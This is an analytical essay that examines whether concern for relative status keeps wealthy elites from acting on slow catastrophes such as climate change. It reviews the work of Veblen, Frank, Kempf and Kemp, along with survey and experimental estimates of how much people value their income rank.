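# Relative status and positional goods as a reason elites fail to act on slow catastrophes

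## Positional goods, and the argument that status keeps elites from acting

A positional good is one whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. Social critics and economists have written about such goods since the late nineteenth century, often to explain why people in rich countries keep spending more without becoming noticeably happier. Some writers also use the idea to explain inaction on shared threats, usually climate change. They argue that if a society's most influential people care chiefly about their standing relative to one another, they may see little reason to pay for protection against a threat that would harm them all alike, however grave it is.

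In this argument, elites are people whose wealth or office gives them unusual influence over collective decisions, including ministers of modest means as well as billionaires. A slow catastrophe is a severe loss that builds over years or decades and that only joint action can avert.

### The basic terms

In *How Inequality Caused America's Affordability Crisis* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), Robert Frank, a Cornell economist who has written about status for four decades, gives the example of an interview suit. A candidate for a banking job will make a better first impression in a bespoke suit costing several thousand dollars if rivals wear $500 suits off the rack. Once the rivals buy bespoke suits too, nobody has an advantage and everyone has spent more. This makes the suit a positional good. A headache tablet is almost entirely non-positional, because it works just as well when the neighbours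 have better tablets.

People value most of what they buy partly for its own sake and partly for how it compares with what others have. A house keeps the rain off however big the house next door is, but it may start to feel small after its owner visits a larger one. Economists call the share of the benefit from an extra unit of consumption that comes from having more relative to others the degree of positionality (written γ). It ranges from 0 for something like a headache tablet, which works equally well whatever other people have, to 1 for something people want purely for the comparison.

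People mostly compare their income, wealth or consumption with those of a limited group, called their reference group. Parents planning a daughter's wedding look at the weddings of friends and cousins. Frank thinks Jeff Bezos's $50 million celebration in Venice also affects their budget, though they would scoff at the idea. The guests in Venice spend more on their own parties, which raises what their slightly less wealthy friends expect, and so on down the income scale. As evidence, Frank notes that the average American wedding reception now costs more than double what it did in 1980 after inflation, while median real income grew only modestly. This is suggestive at best, since couples also marry later now and more of them have two salaries.

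A positional externality is the loss one person's higher consumption causes others by lowering their relative position. Frank takes the clearest case from Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi's book *The Two-Income Trap* (2004). American parents sought a second paycheck partly to bid for houses near better schools. Each family that did so slightly lowered the relative position of the others, who responded by doing the same. House prices in the good districts rose, but half of all children still went to bottom-half schools.

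A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and free-riding is taking the benefit while leaving the payment to others. If a dozen households share an unpaved lane and eleven of them pay to resurface it, the twelfth can still drive on the new surface. Averting a slow catastrophe is a public good on the largest scale, so even people who don't care about status have a selfish reason not to contribute. This makes the status argument harder to test than it looks. Inaction by the wealthy is not evidence for it, because free-riding would lead to inaction too.

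How much a concern for rank discourages someone from paying depends on who else pays. A person who contributes while others in the reference group pay nothing loses both money and rank. A binding levy on everyone in the group also takes money, but it can leave their order unchanged. In *How higher taxes will make the rich happier* (Los Angeles Times, 2016), Frank gives the example of an audience that stands up to see better, where nobody sees better than if they had all stayed seated. A spectator who sits down alone sees nothing, but the whole audience can sit down together without anyone losing the view.

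### Where the ideas came from

Thorstein Veblen, an American economist and social critic, coined the phrase "conspicuous consumption" in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) to describe spending meant to be seen by others. Veblen thought that societies produce far more than they need for food, housing and raising children, and that people use the surplus largely to distinguish themselves from one another. In his account, each class copies the one above it, so the habits of the richest set the standard for everybody else.

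Veblen's book has obvious faults as science. In a critical review, *Is ‘conspicuous consumption’ destroying the earth?*, the ecosocialist writer Angus (2012) complains that Veblen offered no evidence, no footnotes and no sources for the instincts on which the theory rests. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to rely on later work that made claims precise enough to check.

In 1949, James Duesenberry proposed the relative income hypothesis, which holds that the share of income a household spends depends more on its place in the income distribution than on its absolute income. This would explain why, in the statistics of the time, richer families saved a larger share of their income than poorer ones in any given year, yet the share families saved did not rise as the whole country got richer. Duesenberry added that households find it hard to cut back from a level of consumption they have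 already reached.

The term "positional good" comes from *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) by Fred Hirsch, an Austrian-born British economist. Hirsch argued that growth can give everyone more food and heating, but it cannot give everyone a better degree than the other applicants for a job. He used the term broadly, both for things people want in order to be superior to others and for things like land in a quiet spot, which are positional only because the supply is fixed or because crowding spoils them. Frank and others have often preferred the first, narrower sense.

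The difference matters when interpreting the motives of wealthy people. Someone with no vanity who wants the best view in the city still needs to be richer than the other bidders.

Frank's *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) treated status as something people pay for, sometimes without noticing. Only some people in a firm can rank near the top, and they depend on colleagues who accept ranking lower. Frank argued that pay reflects this, since the most productive workers in a firm accept less than they bring in and the least productive get more, and that the difference is roughly the price of rank.

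### Four premises

The argument that status keeps elites from acting runs as follows:

1. The wealthy care mainly about their rank.
2. A slow catastrophe leaves their rank intact.
3. Paying to avert it costs them rank.
4. Their choices decide whether society acts.

It follows that society fails to act, even where everyone, the wealthy included, would be better off if it did.

This four-step version is a reconstruction from several authors. The French environmental journalist Hervé Kempf comes closest to making the full argument, in an essay that Void Network has republished in English. Drawing on Veblen, Kempf argues that societies do not adopt policies that would halt the ecological crisis because an oligarchy competing through conspicuous consumption blocks change. It does so directly, through its hold on politics, business and the media, and indirectly, because everybody else copies its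 way of life. Kempf's essay supplies the first and last premises but does not spell out the middle two, which have to come from elsewhere. An objection that refutes the four-step argument may therefore not apply to Kempf, or to anyone else who holds only part of it.

Kempf's case that the wealthy care mainly about rank is largely anecdotal. In Ara's interview *Hervé Kempf* (2026), his evidence is that Elon Musk wants a bigger spaceship than Bezos and that billionaires compete over yachts. Frank makes a better argument in Behavioral Scientist's *The Mother of All Cognitive Illusions*, an extract from a 2020 book. He argues that prosperous people already own everything anyone could reasonably need, so they are left wanting special things, and "special" is relative. There are only so many penthouses overlooking Central Park, and getting one means outbidding the other buyers.

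This premise depends mostly on the word "mainly", since nearly everybody cares about rank to some degree. Evidence that wealthy people give up absolute income for higher rank, and do so more readily than other people, would support it. Evidence that they care no more about rank than anyone else, or that they spend heavily on things such as health and safety that are worth having regardless of what other people have, would count against it.

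Frank also appeals to research on happiness, but he overstates the agreement in the field when he calls it perhaps the least controversial finding that across-the-board rises in most private consumption do little beyond raising the standard of what people consider adequate. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, review the dispute, which began when Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer people within a country were more satisfied with life but that average satisfaction did not seem to rise as a country grew richer. A popular explanation is that satisfaction depends on relative income. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers dispute the pattern itself, finding that satisfaction does rise with national income, though each extra dollar adds less. Easterlin and colleagues reply that the link disappears over long enough periods. Resolving this dispute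 would still not settle the premise, because the research is about the average citizen and the premise is about the rich.

Writers on this subject tend to argue that the rich are insulated from a slow catastrophe, which is slightly different from arguing that it leaves their rank intact. Mother Jones' *How the Rich Are Destroying the Earth Smashes Capitalism* (2008), a review of Kempf's book, attributes the insulation view to Kempf. The geographer Jared Diamond applies it to the Maya kings in Diamond (2005), *The Ends of the World as We Know Them*, a newspaper essay that History News Network excerpted. The kings could surely see the forests vanishing and the hills eroding, but they stayed well fed by taking from commoners, and they were busy fighting one another and showing off their wealth.

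However, members of an elite can keep their rank without being insulated, that is, without losing less than other people, as long as they lose together. A billionaire who loses half a fortune keeps the same place if all the other billionaires lose half of theirs. The relevant evidence is therefore how losses are distributed within the elite. If climate damage ruins owners of coastal property but spares owners of software companies, the ranking changes, and those likely to fall have a status motive to prevent the damage.

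A severe enough catastrophe may also destroy the ranking. Diamond concludes that the Maya elite had only secured the privilege of being "among the last to starve". The premise that the ranking survives seems most plausible for moderate, drawn-out damage and least plausible for the disasters that worry people most. The argument could still hold if elites do not see the collapse coming, but then ignorance explains much of their inaction.

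A wealthy person who pays alone usually loses rank, at least in wealth. Frank argues that a binding levy on all the wealthy would not have this effect, and this argument is central to his work on taxation. If all the wealthy pay higher taxes, their bidding power relative to one another stays the same, and the same penthouses go to the same people. Frank imagines two worlds. In one, taxes are light, and the richest drivers buy $333,000 Ferraris but drive them on potholed roads. In the other, taxes are heavier, and they drive $150,000 Porsches on smooth roads. The Porsche is still the best car anyone there owns, and Frank says no serious driver would prefer the Ferrari on potholed roads.

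Frank argues that many wealthy people resist taxes because of an honest mistake. Asked to imagine a tax rise, people search their memories for something similar. High earners in the United States have few tax rises to remember, because the top marginal rate fell from 70 percent in 1966 to 50 percent in 1982 and stands at 37 percent in Frank's account. Instead they remember a divorce, a lost lawsuit or a house fire. Those events cut one person's income while everyone else's carried on as before, so they did lower that person's rank. On this view premise 3 is false of a binding levy, but the wealthy believe it, and their belief may be enough to explain inaction.

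Frank's reasoning has limits. A progressive tax keeps the order of the bidders but narrows the gaps between them, and someone who enjoys being far ahead would mind that. A levy also has to cover the whole reference group. Frank concedes that American buyers might lose trophy properties to foreign oligarchs who had not paid the tax, and proposes a charge on purchases by non-residents. Any elite whose members compare themselves with peers abroad could face the same problem, because a national levy would make them poorer relative to those peers.

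Paying might even raise a person's standing. Kempf says rivalry can help ecology, and points to French cities where a good bicycle has begun to look more stylish than a big car. The economist Vlad Tarko is more hopeful. His abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *Polycentric Status Contests*, describes a model in which markets tend to break up the worst status hierarchies into competing ones and turn damaging contests into contests for prestige. If that is right, a donor who loses rank in wealth may gain it in another hierarchy.

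So premise 3 would gain support if people who pay lose standing with their peers, or expect to. It would lose support if generosity earned them admiration. Accepting a binding levy but refusing to pay alone would be weak evidence for the premise, because a plain free-rider does the same. Someone protecting their status and a free-rider would be easier to distinguish by how large a levy each will accept.

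**Do elites' choices decide whether society acts?** Frank, in *Why the Rich Have an Interest in Paying Higher Taxes*, says that American politicians of both parties listen carefully to the demands of millionaires and billionaires. Yet in the 2026 article Frank also points out that tax rates are a political decision and that low- and middle-income voters greatly outnumber wealthy ones. Cases where the two groups want different things would show which group's preferences policy follows. Where ordinary voters are just as reluctant to pay, elite preferences explain little of the failure to act.

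One of Frank's own surveys shows how hard it can be to tell what ordinary voters want. About twenty years ago, he had Cornell's Survey Research Institute ask Americans about repealing the estate tax, using two versions of the question. When the question didn't mention the consequences, people favoured repeal by nearly three to one. When interviewers reminded people that repeal would mean some mix of other taxes, spending cuts and borrowing, they opposed it by almost four to one. Opinion that shifts this easily can be swayed by whoever frames the question, which may well be the wealthy, but the public could also change its mind without their approval.

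Kempf qualifies the premise by arguing that the super-rich are too few for their restraint to make much difference to the climate, and that most of the reduction in consumption would have to come from the Western middle classes. Kempf claims that the middle classes will refuse to consume less while inequality stays as it is. Angus rejects the whole approach, arguing that firms must grow or go under and that they spend billions on advertising to create the wants that Veblen attributed to human nature. If Angus is right, replacing every status-conscious billionaire with a modest one would change little, because competition would push the replacements into the same decisions.

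### Kemp on status and hierarchy

Luke Kemp (not to be confused with Kempf) studies societal collapse at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *'Self-termination is most likely'*, a 2025 Guardian interview, Carrington summarizes Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* as finding that "status-obsessed elites" lead otherwise egalitarian people into collapse. Kemp draws this conclusion from more than 400 societies over 5,000 years.

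Kemp explained the reasoning at greater length that year on the podcast The Great Simplification. A "Goliath" is a collection of dominance hierarchies, meaning rankings that people enforce with violence: master over slave, men over women, rich over poor. Early Goliaths required resources that rulers could easily see, steal and store, such as grain; weapons that a small group could monopolise; and land that was hard to leave. Those conditions explain where hierarchies arose. Kemp uses psychology, above all competition for status, to explain why people built hierarchies rather than something more like a large cooperative. Higher-status people in traditional societies tend to have more children, and more of those children survive.

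Kemp treats the same impulse as one of several roots of the present global predicament. The others are antisocial personality traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, the corrupting effect of power, and the tendency of frightened people to turn to strongmen. Kemp also distinguishes status won by prestige, as when a good hunter feeds the group, from status taken by domination. Nomadic foragers often kept the second kind in check. In one group, people would complain that a hunter's fine kill was puny, to stop the hunter from growing proud.

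This supports a weaker claim than premise 1. Everyone wants status to some degree, and hierarchies select people who want it badly, but that does not show that the wealthy would sacrifice absolute comfort for it. The mechanism is also different. Kemp describes elites who create danger by pursuing dominance, whereas the four premises describe elites who decline to pay to remove a danger, whoever created it. Both could be true of the same people, but the remedies would differ, because a levy that leaves everyone's rank unchanged does not restrain someone who is trying to dominate the rest.

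### A related argument that does without status

Several writers reach a similar conclusion by starting from inequality. Robeyns (2025) argues in *Why Economic Inequality Should be Central to Strategies for the Future* that humanity will not get much closer to sustainable development without tackling extreme concentrations of wealth. *The Spirit Level at 15* (2024), a report on the effects of inequality, argues that inequality intensifies status competition, which feeds consumerism, and that it also lowers the political will to put the environment ahead of growth. This claim is about whole populations, and it could hold even if the richest people did not care about rank.

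Schmidt and Juijn offer the most careful version of the argument. They ask whether reducing income inequality within rich countries would do good over the short, medium and very long term. For the very long term, they consider whether inequality raises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects, from causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or misaligned AI. They conclude that it probably does, but call this conclusion somewhat speculative.

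Schmidt and Juijn argue mainly that inequality increases existential risk through its effects on institutions. High inequality makes elite capture more likely, meaning that laws and public bodies come to serve the interests of a few. Captured institutions invest less in public goods, and protection against existential risk is largely a public good. Inequality also tends to reduce trust, which joint action requires. Status plays only a minor part in their argument. It is one explanation for Easterlin's pattern, and competition through conspicuous consumption is one of several possible reasons why greater inequality has recently been associated with higher carbon emissions in rich countries. They say it hardly matters for their purposes which of those reasons is most influential.

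Schmidt and Juijn then consider whether a powerful elite might be good for the long-term future. They give the Open Philanthropy Project as an example of the wealthy donors who pay for a significant part of the research on existential risk. Rich people may also discount the future less than others do, and so be more willing to invest in distant benefits.

They reply to the point about donors that private funding requires only that some people have large fortunes, not that those people control public institutions. They add that reducing income inequality is unlikely to eliminate big donors. They also doubt that elites' patience would carry over into policy, because many different members of the elite would have to press for the same long-term aims over many years, and lobbying usually works by seizing short openings. In the 2024 journal version, they added that someone can wait patiently for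 a good return on an investment without caring about people in the far future, and that it would be a coincidence if seeking that return and helping those people called for the same policies.

The reply about donors is the stronger of the two. It separates having money from having political control, and the good that donors do needs only the money. The reply about patience is more of a conjecture, because companies and families sometimes lobby for the same thing for decades. Schmidt and Juijn's example of a short-sighted interest, the oil and gas industry, also has concentrated and well-organised influence. The industry illustrates the contrast with the status argument too, since an oil producer who doesn't care about rank still has a financial reason to oppose a carbon tax.

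## Measuring how much people care about relative position

If "mainly" means more than half, the premise that the wealthy care mainly about their rank is the claim that γ, the degree of positionality, is above 0.5 for them. Researchers have mostly measured γ in students, employees and the general public, so their estimates cannot directly show whether this is true. The estimates do provide a baseline for comparison and show how reliable such measurements are.

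Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, define γ formally. They write a person's well-being as a function u of consumption, c, and relative consumption, R. An extra unit of consumption raises well-being directly, through what it buys, and indirectly, because it also raises R. The indirect gain divided by the total gain is γ:

γ = (u_R × R_c) / (u_c + u_R × R_c)

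Here u_c is the gain from a little more consumption with relative position held fixed, u_R is the gain from a little more relative position, and R_c is how much an extra unit of consumption raises R. If an extra $100 adds 55 units of well-being through what it buys and 45 through comparison with other people, γ is 0.45.

Nobody can observe these gains, so economists have tried to infer them from hypothetical choices, surveys of life satisfaction, and what happens when people learn what others earn.

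### Choices between imagined societies

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published the best-known survey question about relative position. Respondents chose between earning $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both cases, so the second income would buy twice as much. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, report that 48 percent preferred the first option. When the choice was between one week of vacation while others had none and two weeks while others had four, only 20 percent chose the single week.

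A single choice only separates people whose γ is above some threshold from people whose γ is below it, and with these incomes the threshold is about 0.3. Someone with a γ of 0.35 and someone with a γ of 1 would both take the $50,000, so the 48 percent figure doesn't show that people care about relative and absolute income in roughly equal measure.

To narrow γ down, researchers have to repeat the question with different amounts. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002) did this with Swedish students in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*. The students picked the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content. One choice was between a society where the grandchild earned $2,500 a month and the average was $3,000, and one where the grandchild earned $2,300 and the average was $2,000. Asking about a grandchild was meant to help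 the students forget their own circumstances. Most cared about relative income, but absolute income usually mattered to them as well.

Getting from such choices to a value of γ requires an assumption about how people compare. A common one is that they look at the ratio of their own income, x, to the average income, x̄. Well-being, v, is then

v = x^(1−γ) × (x/x̄)^γ = x / x̄^γ

When γ is 0, only the person's own income counts. When γ is 1, only the ratio does. Alpizar and colleagues give an example in which the grandchild earns $2,500 in society A, where the average is $3,000, and $2,040 in society B, where the average is $2,000. Suppose a respondent finds the two equally good. Then

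2,500 / 3,000^γ = 2,040 / 2,000^γ

Rearranging gives 2,500/2,040 = (3,000/2,000)^γ, or 1.225 = 1.5^γ. Taking logarithms gives γ = ln 1.225 / ln 1.5, which is 0.5. A respondent who prefers B would give up $460 a month to move the grandchild from below the average to just above it, so has a γ higher than 0.5, while one who prefers A has a γ lower than 0.5.

People might instead compare by subtraction, so that v = x − γx̄. The same indifference then implies γ = 460/1,000 = 0.46. The two formulas also give similar thresholds for Solnick and Hemenway's income question, 0.33 under the first and 0.29 under the second.

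Alpizar and colleagues asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica to choose between the societies in seven such pairs. Society A stayed the same, while the grandchild's income in society B fell with each question. The point at which a student switched from B to A gave upper and lower limits for that student's γ. After the researchers dropped the 13.5 percent of students whose answers were inconsistent, the mean γ was 0.45 using ratios and 0.40 using subtraction.

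Hardly any students were close to that mean. For 44 percent, γ was below 0.125. Another 31 percent chose society B every time, including in the last question, where the grandchild earned 200,000 colones against an average of 240,000. In society A the grandchild earned 300,000 against an average of 360,000. Both incomes are five-sixths of the average, so these students made the grandchild a third poorer without improving the ratio. Alpizar and colleagues suspect that some respondents followed a simple rule to save effort, or liked to think of themselves as people who do (or don't) care about status.

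The 44 percent of students at the low end answered more sensibly. In the first question, the grandchild earned the same amount in both societies, so a student who cared nothing about relative income had no reason to prefer either. These students split almost exactly in half, as they would have if they had chosen at random.

Someone who turns down the higher income may want to be equal to others rather than ahead of them. Mageli (2021), in *Levels and Subjects*, therefore gave 1,119 Americans a third option, which was to earn exactly the average. In one version they could earn $4,000 a month where the average was $4,600, $3,400 where the average was $2,800, or $3,400 where the average was also $3,400. Across all versions of the income question, 43 percent chose to be ahead, 32 percent took the highest income and 25 percent chose equality. With only two options, some of those who chose equality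 might have looked like status-seekers.

Mageli also tested whether people answer differently for an imagined grandchild than for themselves. Of those who answered for a grandchild, 46 percent chose the income that put the grandchild ahead, compared with 39 percent of those who answered for themselves. Perhaps people admit to envy more readily on somebody else's behalf. Or they may be guessing what makes people happy in general rather than saying what they want.

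Despite these problems, the three sets of answers agree quite well about income. The share of people with a γ above roughly 0.3 was 48 percent for Solnick and Hemenway and 43 percent for Mageli. In Costa Rica, 52 percent were above 0.25 and 42 percent were above 0.5. But none of the respondents had anything to gain or lose by their choice, so their answers may still be a poor guide to what people do with real money.

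### Life satisfaction and other people's incomes

Surveys of life satisfaction avoid imaginary choices altogether. Researchers take people's ratings of their own lives and use a regression, a statistical method for estimating how an outcome varies with one factor while others stay fixed. A typical version is

satisfaction = a × ln(own income) − b × ln(reference income) + other factors

where reference income is the average income of the person's presumed reference group. The logarithms mean that a 10 percent rise counts equally at every income. If other people's income doesn't matter, b is zero.

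The ratio b/a corresponds to γ, because the logarithm of the ratio formula above is ln x − γ ln x̄. If b equals a, then γ is 1, and a pay rise that everyone gets does not change satisfaction.

Ferrer-i-Carbonell (2002), in *Income and Well-being*, ran regressions of this type on a large German survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Respondents rated their happiness with life from 0 to 10. The regressions controlled for age, education, family size, employment and other factors, and used the repeated interviews to correct for optimists' tendency to give high scores whatever their situation. The reference group's income was about as important as the respondent's own. Taken literally, that puts γ close to 1, about twice the estimate from hypothetical choices.

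*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer 2005) matched interviews from 1987 to 1994 with 8,944 Americans living in couples to average earnings in their local area. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7. Among people with the same income, those with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as a similar fall in one's own income. This too implies a γ near 1.

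Both results depend on a guess about whom people compare themselves with. Luttmer assumed it was their neighbours, and Ferrer-i-Carbonell assumed it was people of similar age and education in the same part of Germany. *Where the streets have no name* casts doubt on Luttmer's choice. It found that the Americans it studied were much more likely to compare their income with that of family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with that of people on their street or in their town. Using census and tax data, it also found that local incomes made no difference to well-being after controlling for a person's own income. This contradicts Luttmer's result, and I don't see how a difference in γ alone could reconcile the two.

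Rich neighbours also affect people in ways that have nothing to do with rank. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016), another American study, lists four: they help pay for public goods, they raise the cost of living, they change what people expect to earn in future, and people may envy them or be glad for them. Having richer people close by was associated with greater well-being, while having richer people across the wider region was associated with less. One explanation is that prosperous neighbours bring better schools, while a prosperous region mostly brings higher rents. If so, part of what looks like concern for rank in these regressions is the effect of higher rents.

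The effect on expectations works in the opposite direction. Albert Hirschman compared it to a traffic jam in a tunnel, where drivers cheer up when the next lane starts to move because they expect theirs to move soon. *So far so good* applies this idea to age, partly with data from the same German survey that Ferrer-i-Carbonell used. Across all ages combined, people were less satisfied with their lives when comparable people earned more. But West Germans under 45 were more satisfied, presumably because well-paid colleagues are a good sign for someone with most of a career ahead. If so, b understates how much young people care about rank, because their hopes offset some of their envy.

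These errors do not cancel predictably, so a γ of 1 from a satisfaction survey is weaker evidence than it looks, even with a large sample.

### The Easterlin dispute

A γ near 1 would explain Easterlin's finding that growth does not seem to make countries happier. If everyone's income rises by 10 percent, the average also rises by 10 percent, and the ratio formula implies that each person gains only 1 − γ times as much happiness as they would from being the only one to get a rise. That gain is zero if γ is 1, but if γ is 0.45, slightly more than half of it remains, and decades of growth ought to raise the happiness people report in surveys.

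Ferrer-i-Carbonell cites the economist Juliet Schor's observation that the share of Americans who called themselves "very happy" peaked in 1957.

In their 2008 reply, Stevenson and Wolfers disputed the flat trend and also compared how steeply satisfaction rises with income within countries and between them. They found the two slopes to be similar. If people cared mostly about their position relative to compatriots, the slope between countries should be much flatter, because a person with an average income has the same relative position in a poor country as in a rich one. They concluded that absolute income matters a good deal and relative income less than others had thought. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner treat this finding as an exception in happiness research, most of which supports the view that people care about relative income.

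Easterlin's reply, restated in 2020 with Kelsey O'Connor, is that happiness falls in recessions and recovers in booms, so a short series will show happiness moving with income even without a long-run link. This is a reasonable point about the trend over time, but it does not address the comparison between countries.

Even a flat trend would not prove that γ is 1. Alpizar and colleagues explain that some economists argue people judge their happiness against a norm that rises with their society's income. "Very happy" would then describe a happier person in a rich society than in a poor one, and the surveys would understate the improvement. People may also get used to their own higher income, which would flatten the trend even if nobody compared themselves with their neighbours.

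David Friedman, in *Relative vs Absolute Wealth and Revealed Preference*, suggests looking at migration instead. Moving from a rich country to a poor one usually raises a person's relative position, and moving the other way usually lowers it. Friedman's impression, offered without data, is that far more people move from poor countries to rich ones, which suggests that absolute wealth matters more. This counts somewhat against a γ of 1. But migrants may still compare themselves with people back home, in which case moving to a rich country may greatly improve their relative position as they see it.

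### Learning what other people earn

Surveys of life satisfaction struggle to separate cause from coincidence because researchers can't choose who gets rich neighbours. Experiments with information about pay do this better. In 2012 David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez published a study of staff at the University of California, whose salaries had recently become searchable on a public website. The researchers told a random selection of employees about the site and later surveyed them along with employees they had not told. Among those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation, being told about the site lowered satisfaction with pay and with the job, and made them more likely to look for another one. It did not make those above the median more satisfied.

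In a 2020 paper, Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied a larger change. Norwegian tax records became easy to search online in 2001, so anyone could look up what a neighbour or colleague earned. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, Perez-Truglia found that this widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29 percent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 percent. Easier access to the records made everyone's relative position much easier to see without making the rich any richer.

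In both cases people could look up others and be looked up themselves, so some of the effect may come from pride or embarrassment at being seen. That matters for status in Veblen's sense, but it differs from privately caring about one's rank.

*Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people learned their income rank privately. Working with Finland's statistics office, the researchers surveyed about 6,600 mid-career Finns. Participants first guessed their income rank among people of the same age, occupation, education and municipality, and in the country as a whole, with a €5 bonus for accuracy. The researchers then told most of them their true rank in one of these groups, usually chosen at random, and told a control group nothing.

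Nine in ten people underestimated their national rank, and guesses across the whole sample were 22 percentage points too low on average. Someone who learned that they ranked ten points higher among people their own age than they had thought became about 0.11 standard deviations more satisfied with their income. In all four narrower groups, each additional ten points by which people's actual rank exceeded their guess raised satisfaction by between 0.07 and 0.10 standard deviations.

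For national rank, the size of the surprise made no detectable difference to people's satisfaction. Xu and colleagues conclude that people care more about narrow groups, and that studies of national comparisons may underestimate the importance of rank. That is probably right, but the national result is odd, because news of national rank seems to have pleased people by about the same amount however wrong they had been. The coefficients imply that a person who had underestimated their national rank by 22 points became about 0.17 standard deviations more satisfied on learning it.

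*Which Ponds Do We Choose, and Why?* (Metsälampi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that narrow groups matter, because its participants could choose what to learn. Of the participants, 45.1 percent asked for their rank within their occupation and only 5.4 percent for their national rank. Twice as many said they wanted to check whether they ranked low as whether they ranked high, which suggests that they wanted the information more for practical uses, such as salary negotiation, than for the pleasure of status. Indeed, official records show that people who learned they ranked lower in their occupation than they had believed went on to earn more that year.

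People can be interested in others' pay for reasons other than rank, so the underpaid Californians who started thinking about other jobs may have been reacting as much to a useful fact about the market as to hurt pride.

The Finnish results also suggest that income rank has a modest effect on overall life satisfaction. Learning their rank clearly changed how people felt about their income, but the effect on life satisfaction was smaller, imprecise and mostly indistinguishable from zero. But seeing one number on a screen is a weak treatment compared with living for years among richer or poorer people.

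The studies by Card, Perez-Truglia, Xu and their co-authors are stronger evidence than the surveys that relative income affects people. However, they do not give a value for γ. People learned more about their rank while their absolute income stayed the same, so the results cannot show how much absolute income people would give up for a higher rank.

The experiments also cast doubt on describing the concern for rank with a single number. In California, coming out below the median hurt people but coming out above it did not help them, much as Duesenberry would have predicted. Ferrer-i-Carbonell found a similar asymmetry in some groups of Germans. Xu and colleagues found little sign of one in Finland, although so few Finns had overestimated their rank that it would have been hard to detect. If people do mind falling behind more than they enjoy getting ahead, γ is higher for a loss of rank than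 for a gain.

### How large γ is, and for which goods

Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner (2023), in *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy*, summarise the evidence as suggesting that up to 50 or 60 percent of the benefit from extra consumption may come from having more than others. Together with the Costa Rican estimates, this supports a γ of about 0.4 to 0.6 for the average person. The true figure could well be lower, because hypothetical questions set other people's income next to one's own, which seldom happens in life, and two-option questions can count egalitarians as status-seekers. Satisfaction surveys give figures near 1, but these seem too easily distorted by rents, expectations and guessed reference groups to outweigh this.

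An average in this range means that the ordinary person gives roughly equal weight to absolute and relative income. Individuals vary widely, though, and many of the Costa Rican students were at one extreme or the other. The average also doesn't show whether γ rises with wealth.

γ for income also depends on what people buy. Alpizar and colleagues show that it is an average of the γ for each good, weighted by how much of an extra unit of income people spend on that good. They estimated γ for four goods by asking respondents to imagine that the grandchild's employer provided each one as a benefit. Mageli's figures are the shares of people whose choice to be ahead of others implied a γ above 0.33.

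| Good | Mean γ in Alpizar and colleagues | Share choosing to be ahead in Mageli |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | not measured | 55% |
| Housing | 0.56 | 25% (house), 22% (apartment) |
| Cars | 0.55 | not measured |
| Income | 0.45 | 43% |
| Vacation | 0.41 | 25% |
| Insurance | 0.41 | not measured |

Test scores are highly positional because a university with limited places cares how an applicant compares with the others. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents cared most about relative position in their own attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least in vacation time.

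Housing was the most positional good in Costa Rica, but Mageli's respondents were no keener to be ahead in the size of their house than in days of vacation. The Costa Rican question was about a home's market value, which also reflects its location and quality, and it did not offer equality as an option. Either difference might explain the conflicting results, which are a reason not to treat any ranking of goods as fixed.

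Vacation and insurance are the least positional goods in the Costa Rican results, though 0.41 is still surprisingly high. Alpizar and colleagues think the real values may be lower, because a survey makes every good equally visible, whereas neighbours can see a new car but rarely know how well its owner is insured.

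## Whether the wealthy care more about rank than other people do

The premise that the wealthy care mainly about their rank requires γ to be above 0.5 for them. Two other claims are easy to mistake for it. The first is that the wealthy care more about rank than other people do, which would be true even if γ were 0.2 for ordinary people and 0.3 for the wealthy. The second is that people who seek status are more likely to become rich or powerful. That would fill elites with status-seekers, but heirs would be no different from anyone else, and getting rich would not make a person care more about rank.

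Estimates of γ for rich people are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from comparing better-off and worse-off members of the general public, or from surveys of how happy rich people are.

### Concern for rank at different incomes

γ could rise with income even if everybody had the same tastes. Suppose again that an extra $100 adds 55 units of well-being through what it buys and 45 through comparison with others, so that γ is 0.45. To someone with ten times the income, the things that $100 buys matter less, and might add only 20 units. If the comparison still added 45, γ would be 45/65, or 0.69. But $100 also does less for a rich person's standing, because rich people tend to compare themselves with other rich people. If the gain from comparison shrank in the same proportion, to about 16 units, γ would stay at 0.45. The ratio formula behind many of the estimates assumes that γ is the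 same at every income, so it can't settle which of these happens.

Mageli's survey of Americans allows a partial test, because different respondents saw different amounts of money. In the version with the lowest amounts, being ahead of others meant earning $1,700 a month rather than $2,000. In the version with the highest, it meant earning $6,800 rather than $8,000, which is 15 percent less in both cases. The share who chose to be ahead rose from 40 percent to 45 percent, and the estimated effect was about 9 percentage points after adjusting for respondents' backgrounds. That fits the idea that people care more about rank once they have plenty. However, respondents' own incomes made no detectable difference to their choices. The average respondent earned between $3,000 and $4,000 a month, so few can have been rich.

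*The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020) provides more direct evidence that better-off people want status more. Wang describes the work in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Over 1,000 Americans rated their agreement with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". People with higher incomes agreed more strongly, as did those who placed themselves in a higher social class. The researchers found the same pattern among more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

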